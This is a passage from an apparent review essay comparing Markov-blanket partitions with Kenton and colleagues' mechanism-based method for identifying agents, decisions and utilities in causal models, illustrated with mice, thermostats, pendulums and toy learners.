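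This is a good answer to the objection that sparse coupling doesn't produce a blanket. Beck and Ramstead adopt it, and say that systems with this coupling don't generally have a Markov blanket at steady state. But it makes the blanket less informative, because independence of paths follows directly from the lack of direct influence between inside and outside, and so gives no further reason to think that the inside is inferring anything.

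The critiques undermine the labels less than the theory around them. According to the table, s is sensory and a is active in both the ring and the chain, whether or not they form a blanket at steady state. But to assign the labels, an analyst has to know the direct influences, which can't be inferred from snapshots alone.

### Finding the boundary in data

In these examples someone has already decided which state is internal. Friston's early method tries to find the inside as well, starting from a matrix of influences. The entry in row j and column k of this matrix, A, is 1 if element k influences element j, and 0 otherwise. The method then computes

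B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA

The three terms pick out each element's causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. In a graph without loops, these together make up the element's blanket. The method treats a densely connected group of elements as the inside, and the elements that B links to this group as the boundary. Boundary elements influenced by the outside are sensory, and the rest are active. Friston illustrates the theory with a simulated "primordial soup" of many small, interacting chaotic systems.

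In the ring, the boundary and its labels depend on which state is chosen as the inside. If i is the inside, B correctly gives s and a as the boundary, with s sensory and a active. But all four states are equally well connected, so the method gives no basis for choosing i. If s is the inside instead, e becomes sensory and i becomes active.

A method that uses a fixed matrix also can't follow a moving boundary. Beck and Ramstead tried an earlier method, based on the forces between elements, on a simulated Newton's cradle, a row of hanging balls. The method found a single object centred on the middle ball, however many balls were swinging.

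In *Causal blankets*, Rosas and colleagues (2020) start with recordings over time of a system already divided into an inside and an outside. The sensory variable is the smallest summary of the outside's past that, when combined with the inside's past, predicts the inside's next state as well as the outside's whole past would. The active variable is defined the same way, with inside and outside swapped. Such a pair always exists, even if the system has memory or is not in a steady state.

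Suppose a thermostat turns on the heating whenever the room is below 20 degrees. The room's temperature can have any value, but the thermostat's next state depends only on whether it is below 20, so the sensory variable is a single yes or no. The room responds only to whether the heating is on, so that is the active variable. The temperature of the thermostat's circuit board is part of neither variable, because it makes no difference to the room.

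This method constructs boundary states from predictive relationships, whereas the four-way partition looks for them among the system's own variables. The word "causal" can therefore be misleading. For example, if an analyst records a barometer but not the clouds, the barometer's past readings help to predict when a pedestrian will open an umbrella. The barometer would then be part of the sensory variable even though the pedestrian has never seen it.

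Rosas and colleagues note that the method is less useful when the two halves carry information only in combination. Suppose each half shows a fair coin flip at every step, but the two flips match if the previous two matched and differ otherwise. Neither half's past helps predict the other half's next flip, so the sensory and active variables are both empty. But anyone who sees both halves can predict whether the next flips will match.

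### Boundaries that move

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm, dynamic Markov blanket detection, works out how to divide a system and allows the boundaries to move. They wanted a method that could handle things like flames, whose material changes constantly. Moving boundaries make the search much harder, because the number of possible blankets already grows combinatorially when the boundaries are fixed. The algorithm must also choose among many blankets, since every small patch of a fluid has one at every moment. Beck and Ramstead therefore look for the division that gives the simplest description of the whole system.

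The algorithm receives measurements of many small elements over time, such as the positions of the balls in the cradle. It assumes that a few hidden variables drive these elements, some for the environment, some for the boundary and some for the object inside. The environment and object variables can affect each other only through the boundary variables. At each moment, every element is labelled environment, boundary or object, and its label determines which hidden variables drive it. An element's label can change over time, but not directly between environment and object.

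To fit this model, the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Estimate each element's labels over time, given the current estimates of the hidden variables.
2. Estimate the hidden variables, given the labels.
3. Update the rules for how the hidden variables change, how they drive the elements and how labels switch.

Beck and Ramstead tested the algorithm on four simulated systems. They ran it at least ten times on each, with 50 rounds of training per run, and kept the run with the highest score on a measure that rewards fitting the data and penalises complexity.

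In Newton's cradle, the most common solution labelled the swinging balls as the object, whichever side they were on, and the nearly still ones as the environment. Balls were part of the boundary only briefly, during collisions, and the rest of the time there was no boundary. In the second most common solution, the still balls were the boundary, a swinging ball on one side was the object and one on the other side was the environment. Beck and Ramstead say that both solutions match ways people see the toy.

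The second system was a burning fuse. The algorithm trained on 200 simulated flames, with temperature, fuel and oxidiser measured at 200 places and 800 time points. It labelled the flame as the object and the front and back of the burning region as its boundary, and these labels moved along the fuse with the flame. Some runs instead labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object, but they scored lower. Surprisingly, the object's hidden variable mostly tracked the release of heat, while the environment's hidden variable tracked the flame's position.

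The third was the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system in which a single point circles one of two regions and occasionally crosses to the other. The algorithm labelled the point "object" near one region, "environment" near the other and "boundary" while crossing. Here the labels describe phases of one point's motion rather than parts of a system. Object and environment are symmetric in the model, so those two labels could have been swapped.

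The last test was a simulation in which particles gather into something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane. Beck and Ramstead allowed up to 11 objects, and the algorithm used five: a disordered state, a simple and a complex membrane, and a disordered and a tight nucleus. At least some of these look like stages in the same part's development.

These results show that the algorithm can follow a moving boundary, which the earlier method couldn't do on the cradle. They are weaker evidence that it finds the right boundary, because the main check was whether the labels seemed sensible to a person. The algorithm also doesn't divide the boundary into active and sensory states. Beck and Ramstead discuss that division as a simple special case, in which the object's policy is how its active states respond to past sensory states, but their model lets both sides influence every boundary variable.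 To label boundary states active or sensory, an analyst would still have to search the fitted rules for boundary variables that only one side drives.

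## Are active states decisions and sensory states observations?

Suppose a mouse smells cheese on its left and turns left. Its smell receptors are sensory states, and the way it turns is an active state. Kenton and colleagues would call the smell an observation and the turn a decision. Both pairs of terms seem to fit the mouse, but they no longer refer to the same things if a machine takes its place.

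### A mouse and a machine that follow the same smell

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on either side and the smell always indicates its location. The floor is as icy as before, so an animal that heads towards the smell gets the cheese 75% of the time. A mouse has learned from experience to head towards the smell. An engineer has built a small wheeled machine with a circuit that always steers it towards the stronger smell.

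Within a single trial, the same arrows describe the mouse and the machine. The cheese's location affects the smell, the smell affects the brain or circuit, and the brain or circuit affects the direction of travel. The direction affects where the mouse or machine ends up, and so whether it gets the cheese. Under the four-way partition, each has a sensory state, which registers the smell, and an active state, which is the direction of travel.

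The two match in more than their arrows. If an experimenter sprays scent on the left, both head left. If the experimenter puts either of them in the right-hand square, it finds cheese there half the time. Every experiment that sets these variables within a trial gives the same results for both, because the mouse has no time to learn anything new.

Now suppose the experimenter permanently changes the ice so that anything that sets off one way slides the other way 75% of the time. At first, the mouse and the machine both get the cheese only 25% of the time. The mouse then learns to head away from the smell and gets back to 75%, while the machine keeps heading towards the smell and stays at 25%. Only the mouse's rule depended on what its movements did, so the direction is a decision in the mouse's case and a chance variable in the machine's.

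Therefore, no procedure can identify decisions from object-level influences alone. It would receive the same input for the mouse and the machine, so it would give the same answer for both and be wrong about one of them. More data of the same kind would not help.

Sensory states and observations don't always match either. A variable is an observation only in relation to a decision, and the machine makes no decisions, so its smell sensor is a sensory state but not an observation. The two can differ even in the mouse. If the mouse remembers where the cheese was yesterday, that memory is an internal state, but it is also an observation because it is available when the mouse decides.

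The boundary labels have one advantage, though. If a mouse can smell the cheese but ignores the smell, the mechanism method finds the link only by imposing a rule that uses the smell. Someone who could record from the mouse's brain might see the smell change the brain's activity, and could call the receptors sensory without retraining the mouse.

### Putting the learning into the model

The best reply is that this comparison leaves out the mouse's habit of following the smell, which is itself a slowly changing state of its brain. If the model includes the habit as another internal state, an arrow runs from the taste of cheese to the habit, while the machine has no such arrow. The influences in the two systems therefore differ, and the boundary approach can distinguish them.

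This seems right, though incomplete. It fits Kenton and colleagues' slot-machine example, where an arrow between mechanisms stands for earlier rounds of play that the modeller left out. But the reply needs more than the free energy literature always provides. For example, in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) assume that the rules governing a system stay fixed over the period of interest, and leave slow learning to other work.

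But an arrow into the habit shows only that experience changes the habit. It doesn't show whether the habit changes because of what the mouse's movements achieve. To see the difference, consider two very simple learners, each of which has a habit of heading either towards the smell or away from it:

- The "switcher" keeps its habit after a trial in which it gets cheese, and changes it after a trial in which it doesn't.
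- The "mood-follower" leaves its habit alone on half of the trials. On the others, it adopts "towards" if it has just had cheese and "away" if it hasn't.

In both learners, the taste of cheese and the current habit affect the next habit, and the habit and the smell affect the direction. Since the two learners have the same arrows, they also have the same boundary labels.

The experimenter now replaces the cheese with scented wax on half of the trials, and both learners' habits change. To apply the decision test, the experimenter repeats this while carrying each learner to the right-hand square on every trial, whichever way it sets off. The table shows how often each one heads towards the smell in the long run:

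| | Cheese on every trial | Wax on half of the trials |
|---|---|---|
| Switcher, moving freely | 75% | 58% |
| Switcher, carried | 50% | 50% |
| Mood-follower, moving freely | 50% | 17% |
| Mood-follower, carried | 50% | 25% |

When the switcher moves freely and there is always cheese, it abandons "towards" after 25% of the trials on which it has that habit and abandons "away" after 75%, so it spends three times as long on "towards". When the experimenter carries it, both habits fail equally often, so it spends equal time on each, however much cheese there is.

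The switcher's response disappears when its movements have no effect, so its direction passes the decision test. The mood-follower still heads towards the smell more often when it has been eating well, whether or not heading there is what feeds it. Its direction is therefore not a decision, even though its graph, including the habit, is identical to the switcher's.

An analyst who knew exactly how each habit changes could calculate these numbers without doing any experiments. That calculation would still be a form of the decision test, and the pattern of influences alone would still not be enough.

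### Active, conservative and strange particles

Friston and colleagues agree that having a boundary doesn't make something an agent. They use the word "particle" for anything with an inside and a boundary of the right kind, and draw three distinctions:

- A particle is active if it has active states, and inert if it has none.
- It is conservative if random fluctuations in its own states are negligible, as they tend to be in large objects, and dissipative if they aren't.
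- It is strange if it is conservative and its active states affect its inside only by way of its sensory states. It is ordinary if its active states influence its inside directly.

Strange particles are proposed as candidates for agents. The internal states of a strange particle have no direct access to the particle's actions, so those actions are among the hidden causes of what the particle senses. The internal states can therefore look as if they are inferring both the particle's actions and what is happening outside it.

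The wheeled machine seems to qualify as a strange particle. Its wheels affect its circuit only by changing what it smells, and it is large enough for noise to make little difference. If the engineer added a wire from the wheels back to the circuit, the machine would become an ordinary particle but would cope with reversed ice no better or worse. Whether a particle is strange depends on object-level influences, so this classification can't distinguish the mouse from the machine either.

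The theory also says that conservative particles with active states look as if they are minimising an expected cost while gathering information. The cost measures how improbable a course of sensations is for that particle. On normal ice the machine usually finds the cheese, so missing it has a high cost. On reversed ice it usually misses the cheese, so if one recalculates the probabilities for those conditions, finding it has a high cost instead. The machine would then look as if it preferred to miss the cheese. The mechanism method doesn't have this problem, because it infers goals from how a rule adapts, and the machine's rule doesn't adapt.

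Friston and colleagues say that their definition rules out panpsychism, the view that everything has some kind of mind, because claims about minds can apply only to active particles. How much the definition rules out depends on how easily something can have active states.

### Which states belong to the agent?

The mechanism method also has a gap, because it groups only decisions and utilities into agents and treats every other variable as a chance variable that belongs to no agent. In the mouse's game graph, the agent consists of the choice of direction and the utility of getting the cheese. If a modeller adds the mouse's brain activity, it may be a chance variable just like the ice, and the graph would not show that the brain is part of the mouse while the ice is part of its surroundings.

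Adding the brain can also change which variable is the decision. Suppose the smell affects a group of brain cells, and their activity makes the legs turn. If learning changes how these cells respond to the smell, while the legs always respond to the cells in the same way, the cells' activity is the decision. The turn is a chance variable, although it is still an active state. If learning instead changes how the legs respond to the cells, the turn is the decision and the cells' activity is an observation, although it is an internal state.

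The four-way partition identifies what is inside, but it does so for many things that aren't agents, such as Kenton and colleagues' pipe-blocking rock. Widening the pipe doesn't change the rock, so the mechanism method finds no decision.

The same rock can still have sensory and active states. The water exchanges heat with the rock's outer layer, the outer layer with a second layer beneath it, and the second layer with the core. The outer layer can be sensory because the core doesn't directly influence it, and the second layer can be active because the water doesn't directly influence it. In a simple linear model, the two layers form an exact Markov blanket if the water and all parts of the rock have equal heat capacities and receive equally strong noise. Hipólito and colleagues' stricter definition would exclude the rock, because its outer layer doesn't directly influence the core.

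Four pendulums in a row, joined by springs, work in the same way. If the last one is the inside, the third is active, the second is sensory and the first is outside. Stiffening one spring makes all four swing differently, but it doesn't change the other springs or the lengths of the pendulums. The motion is object-level, and the rules that produce it stay as they were. (Kenton and colleagues don't allow loops among object-level variables, so their graph would need a separate variable for each pendulum at each moment.)

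| System | Four-way partition | Interventions on mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Rock blocking a pipe | Core inside; outer layer sensory; second layer active | No decision |
| Four pendulums joined by springs | Last pendulum inside; second sensory; third active | No decision |
| Machine that always follows the smell | Circuit inside; smell sensor sensory; direction active | No decision |
| Mouse that relearns | Brain inside; smell receptors sensory; direction active | Direction is a decision; getting the cheese is its utility |

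The last row leaves the brain out of the mechanised graph, as in the original comparison.

### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

As with the ring of four states, nothing about the row of pendulums makes the last one the inside. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues make the same point in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* with a causal graph of twenty variables, where choosing a different inside gives a different blanket. If someone has to choose the inside before finding the blanket, the blanket can't show where an agent ends.

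They call this kind of blanket a Pearl blanket, after Judea Pearl, who introduced the concept. It is a feature of a model, and it simplifies calculations because someone estimating one variable can ignore everything beyond its blanket. A Friston blanket, in their terms, is supposed to be a real boundary in the world, such as a cell's membrane. They argue that researchers often conflate the two. Anyone who uses blankets to settle where a mind or an organism ends needs further assumptions, and the philosophical conclusions depend on those assumptions.

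One of Bruineberg and colleagues' main examples is Friston's simulated "primordial soup", in which particles push each other around and also affect each other electrochemically, both only at short range. Friston calculated the boundary around the eight most densely connected particles, and the result looks like a cell with a membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues object that he used only the electrochemical influences in this calculation, without explaining why he left out the other forces. They also find the membrane unsurprising, because if particles affect only their neighbours, the ones that influence a central group will naturally surround it.

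The knee-jerk reflex shows how the labels can go wrong. A doctor's hammer and the patient's motor command both affect the spinal neurons that make the leg kick. If the motor command is internal, the spinal neurons are active. The hammer is then another cause of an active state, which puts it in the patient's blanket even though the doctor is holding it. Under one version of the rules, it also counts as one of the patient's active states. Moving the boundary so that the spinal neurons are internal and the movement is active doesn't help, because somebody else could move the leg.

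The mechanism method would treat this case differently. Suppose every kick now set off a painfully loud alarm, and the patient and doctor both knew it. The patient would probably tense the leg, and the doctor would probably put the hammer away, so the motor command and the hammer blow would both count as decisions. The spinal neurons would keep responding to a tap in the same way, at least over an afternoon, so their activity would be a chance variable.

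One option is to treat "sensory" and "active" as mere names, as Hipólito and colleagues do. Bruineberg and colleagues compare this to a physicist saying that an electron "observes" a proton. The rock and the pendulums then pose no problem, since nobody is claiming that an active state is a decision. But the labels apply so widely that we may learn nothing particular about cognition from them.

The paper drew 35 commentaries. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that the criticism should have gone further, because Friston blankets can't serve the purposes people want them for, even if we accept them as a separate concept. In their response, *The Emperor Is Naked* (2022), Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues sort the debate into three questions: whether Friston blankets are just Pearl blankets, what using them commits people to believing about reality, and what they can explain.

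The example of the mouse and the machine is relevant to the last of these. Even if Friston blankets are real boundaries, both the mouse and the machine have one, so having one can't explain why only the mouse adapts.

### Persistence, control and outside schedules

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, treat Markov blankets as modelling tools and not as the basis of agency. They point out that steady-state probabilities may describe pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms alike. They focus instead on whether a system rebuilds the structures that keep it going. In their account, agency begins when such a system also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of possible futures.

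Like the mechanism method, this excludes the rock and the pendulums, but for a different reason. The two approaches could disagree about a wheeled machine that relearns. Kenton and colleagues would treat its direction as a decision, but López-Díaz and Gershenson might not count it as an agent, since an engineer still has to build and repair it.

Staying in existence is also different from having control over anything. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, measures control by "empowerment", the most information, in bits, that a choice of actions can transmit to the later state of the outside world. If two available actions reliably lead to two different outcomes, empowerment is 1 bit. Tsiokos compares two versions of a small simulated system that are equally able to stay in existence. In one version, the effect of moving left or right also depends on timing. In a two-step test,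 this raised empowerment from 1.12 bits to 1.66 bits.

Tsiokos also includes two checks against false positives. The first is that a system with only one possible action has zero empowerment, however much it moves. The second is a toy system called the "schedule trap", in which an outside schedule determines what happens next and the agent's actions have no effect. The agent's empowerment is therefore 0 bits, but a modeller who mistakes the schedule for the agent's action gets 1 bit.

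Suppose a street lamp runs on a timer, and a modeller counts the timer's setting as an action of the person living opposite. The modeller will then calculate that this person controls the lamp. The calculation can't expose the mistake, because the timer does control the lamp. Intervening on the mechanism could expose it. If an electrician rewired the lamp so that "on" turned it off, the timer would carry on as before. If somebody then came to reset the timer, that would be evidence that they were an agent, but not that the person opposite was.

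Empowerment doesn't separate the mouse from the wheeled machine either. On normal ice, each ends up on the side it set off towards 75% of the time. If one treats the direction as something that could be chosen freely, its empowerment over the final position is

1 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.19 bits

for both of them. It is still 0.19 bits after the ice reverses, because an action that usually has the opposite effect carries just as much information. Empowerment measures what a choice could achieve, which is useful to know, but it doesn't show that anything is choosing.

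*From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026) uses a more demanding control. A small neural network learned to predict a signal with several channels. It also used its internal state to calculate an "action" that altered one of the channels. In the control condition, Ye replaced the action with random noise that did not come from the network but had the same mean, variance and correlation between successive values.

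Ye trained both networks to represent whether they were acting, and they reached accuracies of 95.3% and 91.9%. Ye then removed this part of the training and ran them for another 5,000 steps with all their parameters frozen. The network that produced its own actions was still 94.9% accurate, while the control fell to 53.9%, close to chance. Ye concludes that a network keeps a representation of its own activity only if it helps the network predict what comes next.

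The paper also proposes a measure called agency gain:

agency gain = (prediction error without knowing the action) − (prediction error knowing the action)

Ye checks that a gain is causal by hiding the action from the better-informed predictor, while the action still affects the signal, and seeing whether the predictor's error rises. The schedule trap could make both the measure and this check misleading. Knowing the timer's setting helps someone predict the street lamp, and hiding the setting makes the prediction worse. The comparison with matched noise is therefore better evidence than a positive agency gain alone, because it tests whether the action came from the system.

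But an action can come from a system without being a decision. In these experiments, the rule that turned the network's internal state into an action was random and fixed. If Ye had reversed the action's effect on the signal, that rule would have stayed the same, just as the wheeled machine's rule does on reversed ice.

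## Do the labels depend on how the system is described?

Somebody had to choose a list of variables before comparing the mouse with the wheeled machine. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether a variable is a decision, a utility or a chance variable depends on the list chosen, and they illustrate this with a thermometer.

Suppose a designer draws a blueprint, a workshop builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are either correct or not. The designer can draw the degree marks far apart, which suits Celsius, or close together, which suits Fahrenheit. The workshop follows the blueprint and the customers use Celsius, so the designer draws the marks far apart.

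If the customers switch to Fahrenheit for good, the designer draws the marks close together. The designer also changes the drawing if the workshop starts to misread blueprints, swapping wide and narrow marks. The blueprint's mechanism therefore responds to both other mechanisms, but only the response to the customers' scale is terminal. The response to the workshop would disappear if readings were correct half the time whatever the workshop built. So the blueprint is a decision, the correctness of the reading is a utility and the thermometer is a chance variable.

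A second modeller leaves out the blueprint. When the customers switch to Fahrenheit, new thermometers have narrow marks, so the algorithm labels the thermometer a decision. A third modeller keeps the blueprint but leaves out the correctness of the reading. Nothing in this graph is downstream of the thermometer, so the arrow from its mechanism to the blueprint's mechanism now passes the utility test, and the algorithm labels the thermometer a utility.

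| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

The second model seems to contradict the first, where the thermometer's mechanism responded to nothing, because the mechanism is a different thing in each. In the first model, it is the way the workshop turns a blueprint into a thermometer, which stays the same when the customers change scale. In the second, it is how often each kind of thermometer gets made, which changes when the customers change scale. Kenton and colleagues find all three sets of labels reasonable. For example, somebody did decide to make a particular kind of thermometer, even if the second model doesn't show how.

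In general, if a modeller leaves out a utility, its direct causes are labelled as utilities instead, and if a modeller leaves out a decision, its direct effects are labelled as decisions. A model that contained only the thermometer would have no agent, because the thermometer's mechanism would have no other mechanism to respond to. In the online discussion of the paper, Kenton expected that merging variables would usually not change whether there is an agent, but had no results on this. The number of agents can change, as it does when a coarser graph leaves out the critic of an actor-critic system.

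Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that represent things the modeller is concerned about. It should be clear how to measure and intervene on each variable and its mechanism. The possible values of a variable should cover every case without overlapping, and no value of one variable should rule out a value of another. These conditions exclude badly formed lists of variables, but all three thermometer models seem to meet them.

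### The same mouse with and without mechanisms

Two modellers can also get different answers even when they agree on the variables and the influences between them. In an example from *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and heads towards it. The simplest graph has three ordinary variables: the cheese's side, the mouse's direction and whether the mouse gets the cheese. The cheese's side affects the other two, and the direction affects whether the mouse gets the cheese.

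But one could also treat the cheese's side as a mechanism, since it fixes how the outcome depends on the direction. When the cheese is on the right, going right succeeds, and when it is on the left, going left does. The mouse's direction then responds to a mechanism. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* objects that Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent in the version with mechanisms but not in the version without, even though they are essentially the same model. The paper blames the lack of a definition of "mechanism", and defines its own measure, MEG, on ordinary causal models to avoid the problem. (MEG still depends on the choice of variables.)

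Algorithm 1 stops with an error if ordinary variables have no mechanisms, so it rejects the simple graph instead of finding no agent in it. A modeller could add the missing mechanisms. The algorithm would then find an agent if, for example, the mouse learned to head away from the cheese when doing so earned it a reward.

That settles this disagreement, but the labels can still depend on what the modeller treats as a mechanism. Suppose the experimenter carries the mouse to the right-hand square on every trial, as the decision test requires, and the mouse keeps setting off towards the cheese out of habit.

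- If the cheese's side is an ordinary variable, the mouse's rule is "head towards the cheese". The rule stays the same whatever the experimenter does to the reward, so the direction passes the decision test.
- If the cheese's side is a mechanism, the mouse's direction still responds to that mechanism after the cut. It fails the test and becomes a chance variable.

The mouse behaves identically under both descriptions. Only the second violates the assumption that agents break ties consistently, so the theorem doesn't cover that description.

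Ryan Carey, who co-wrote *Agent Incentives*, raised a broader version of the objection in the online discussion. He agreed that the definition works well for a graph whose variables are already divided into mechanisms and ordinary variables, but a physical system does not come divided this way. Dividing it requires knowing what counts as a policy, and which of the things that shape the policy count as representations of what the system's actions do.

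Representations matter here because an action can't retroactively change the rule that produced it. Slippery ice can affect a mouse's rule only through something like the memory of earlier slips. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and how accurate an ant's belief about a coming battle must be to count as a representation. These questions may have no objectively right answer. Carey concluded that the definition mostly clarifies how hard it is to identify agents.

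*Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) suggests that the difficulty is common. It argues that variables in real data often have no well-defined intervention, so it uses a framework in which the modeller must state which interventions exist. Kenton and colleagues' method needs interventions on every ordinary variable and every mechanism. An experimenter can easily change where the cheese tends to be, but it is much less clear how to replace an ant's rule for fighting without changing the rest of the ant.

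### Getting the mechanisms from repeated rounds

Tom Everitt agreed with Carey that the method relies on a division of the variables. His reply was that if a situation repeats, one can get a natural division just from knowing the ordinary variables. He pointed to the paper's example of an algorithm that plays a slot machine, where the derivation has four steps:

1. Draw two rounds. In the first, the choice of arm X₁ affects the reward U₁. In the second, X₂ affects U₂.
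2. Give each variable a mechanism. For the choices, the mechanisms are the rules for picking an arm, and for the rewards, they are the payout odds. The algorithm learns from the first round, so X₁ and U₁ both have arrows to the second round's rule.
3. Remove X₁ and U₁ by averaging over their possible values. The path from the first round's odds, through U₁, to the second round's rule becomes a direct arrow.
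4. Merge the two rules into one mechanism and the two sets of odds into another. To measure the merged rule, the experimenter measures the second round's rule. To set a merged mechanism, the experimenter sets it in both rounds.

This leaves one choice, one reward and their mechanisms, with an arrow from the odds to the rule. The arrow is terminal, so the choice is a decision and the reward is its utility.

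For example, suppose the algorithm picks an arm at random in the first round, then keeps to it after a win and switches after a loss. The left arm pays out 80% of the time and the right arm 20%. The algorithm can end up on the left by starting there and winning, or by starting on the right and losing:

P(left in round 2) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8

If the experimenter swaps the odds in both rounds, this falls to 0.2. Someone who observes only the second round sees a rule that responds directly to the odds. If both arms pay out with the same probability r, the result is 0.5r + 0.5(1 − r) = 0.5 for any r. So the response disappears when the choice of arm makes no difference, as the decision test requires.

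This answers the objection about the two mouse graphs well, as long as the trials are clearly defined. The side the cheese is on can change from trial to trial, so the modeller has to treat it as an ordinary variable.

The derivation also partly addresses Carey's point. It removes the mouse's earlier slips, among other things, so the experimenter only needs to find out whether the rule changes with the ice, not what in the mouse's brain represents the ice.

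But the modeller still has to decide what counts as a round. Suppose the experimenter runs a hundred trials with a new mouse each week. If a round is one trial, the mouse's direction is a decision, because each mouse learns to cope with reversed ice. If a round is a week, all this learning happens within the round, and the mechanism is how mice learn from one trial to the next. Reversing the ice for several weeks doesn't change how mice learn, so the algorithm finds no decision.

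Some situations have no rounds. A person who reads a notice saying that a lift's buttons are wired the wrong way round will press a different button immediately. In the same discussion, Roman Leventov objected that agents capable of reflection can change their policy after a single event, and that other agents can take this into account. An arrow would then run from an ordinary variable to a mechanism, which Algorithm 1 doesn't allow. One could avoid this by treating the notice as an observation and the person's policy as "do what the notice implies", but that is again a choice about how to describe the system.

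So Everitt's reply works best for cases like computer games and laboratory trials, where most people would agree on what repeats. It helps less with Carey's ant, which may fight only one battle.

### Agents that move

In the examples so far, each decision has had its own variable. Suppose instead that a mouse is crossing a simulated floor of 100 tiles towards some cheese, and a modeller uses one variable for what is on each tile at each moment. None of these variables represents the mouse's decision, because its next move affects whichever tiles are nearby.

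If the cheese moves permanently to another corner, the mouse will move differently from almost any tile. This changes the rules for what appears on almost every tile, so the algorithm might label nearly all the tiles as decisions. If a second mouse were looking for warmth from a heater, the cheese and the heater would also both affect the rules for the same tiles, and the algorithm would probably assign both mice to a single agent.

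Using the tiles as variables also goes against Kenton and colleagues' advice, because a mouse on one tile can't be on another at the same time. The modeller could avoid this by using a variable that moves with the mouse, such as its direction of movement, but would have to know already which pattern on the tiles is the mouse.

*Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) starts from patterns instead. One of its examples is the glider in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. A glider is a group of five "on" cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps, so no cell belongs to it permanently. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) argues that sets of variables are unsuitable as a general definition of an entity. Both works use patterns that specify the values of particular cells at particular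 times, and someone has to choose which patterns count as entities.

A pattern like this already includes everything the entity does, so Biehl and Polani define actions by comparing entities. An entity acts at a given moment if a different entity could have occupied the same cells in identical surroundings and differed from it at the next step. For example, a hungry mouse and a well-fed one could be on the same tile with the same surroundings, and only the hungry one would move towards the cheese. The surroundings at that moment would not be enough to predict the mouse's move.

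For entities with the same past, two surroundings are defined as the same perception if they give the entities' possible futures the same probabilities.

These definitions can handle a moving mouse, but they don't pick out decisions in Kenton and colleagues' sense. Biehl and Polani don't require an action to have a purpose, so even random events can count as actions unless the choice of entities or a later definition of goal-directedness excludes them. An analyst could perhaps first find the mouse with a method that follows moving objects, such as Beck and Ramstead's, and then test whether the mouse's direction adapts.

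### Is the choice of description arbitrary?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a "reference frame". They start from four conditions for agency: the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. A frame specifies how to judge each one:

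- where the boundary is, such as whether a stick is part of the person holding it
- which causal variables to use when looking for the source of an action
- which goals are meaningful, since even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could be said to have that as its goal
- which changes in behaviour count as adaptation

Building on Kenton and colleagues, Abel and colleagues say that in some cases one plausible choice of variables reveals an agent and another doesn't. The farmer who uses seed to train a bird is a better example of this than the thermometer, whose three models all contain an agent. The farmer doesn't show up as an agent in a graph of a single day, but may in a graph of several days.

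Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, though they also suggest one could choose frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that we can't measure goal-directedness objectively and can measure only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their reasons is that a goal can always be specified more finely. For example, the mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it might or might not accept cream cheese.

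An experimenter could test some of these distinctions, for example by using only cream cheese and checking whether the mouse still changes direction when the cheese moves. But the modeller needs a variable for each distinction, and there is no limit to the number of possible distinctions.

The labels seem conditional on the description rather than arbitrary. Once the modeller has chosen the variables, rounds and interventions, the results of the experiments determine the labels, which may differ from what the modeller expected. For example, the rock blocking the pipe doesn't adapt under any choice of description. Jørgensen and colleagues deal with the broken thermostat in a similar way. They accept that anything counts as an agent if its utility is constant, because every action is then equally good. They therefore call an agent "non-trivial" only if its behaviour changes when other mechanisms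 do.

It is also possible to check whether a simpler description is faithful to a more detailed one. The theory of causal abstraction, as *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) explains, aims to say when a high-level model can safely stand in for a low-level one, and provides ways to measure how far it falls short. Jørgensen and colleagues extend the theory to models with mechanisms. Roughly, their test compares two calculations:

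- intervene in the detailed model, then summarise the result
- translate the intervention into the simpler model's terms, then carry it out there

The simpler model passes if it gives the same probabilities as the more detailed one for every intervention that can be translated between them. The coarse actor-critic graph passes, which justifies treating the actor and critic together as one agent that maximises reward.

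Jørgensen and colleagues also tried an approximate version on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. The citizens vote on how much their country should pollute, and the experimenters change the citizens' preferences. A simpler model treats each country as a single agent with preferences of its own. How well it works depends on the voting system:

| Voting system | Error in predicting pollution, compared with assuming the change has no effect |
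|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, which charges voters for their effect on others | 95.0% lower |
| Median vote | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator, where one randomly chosen citizen decides | 9.3% higher |

A modeller is free to describe all three kinds of country as agents, but the description is accurate only for the first two.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under two conditions, a high-level variable can't be a non-trivial agent if none of the detailed mechanisms behind it responds to anything. First, the test must take a strict form, in which every setting of the simpler model's mechanisms corresponds to some intervention in the detailed model. Second, the variable's direct causes must keep all the detail of the variables they summarise.

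Leaving detail out of a model can make a fixed rule seem to change. Suppose a cat flap opens for cats but not for dogs, and the model records only whether an animal is there. If dogs replace the cats, the flap seems to change its rule from "open for animals" to "stay shut", although the flap itself hasn't changed. Kenton and colleagues' decision test would detect this mistake, because the apparent change would still occur if opening the flap had no effect on anything.

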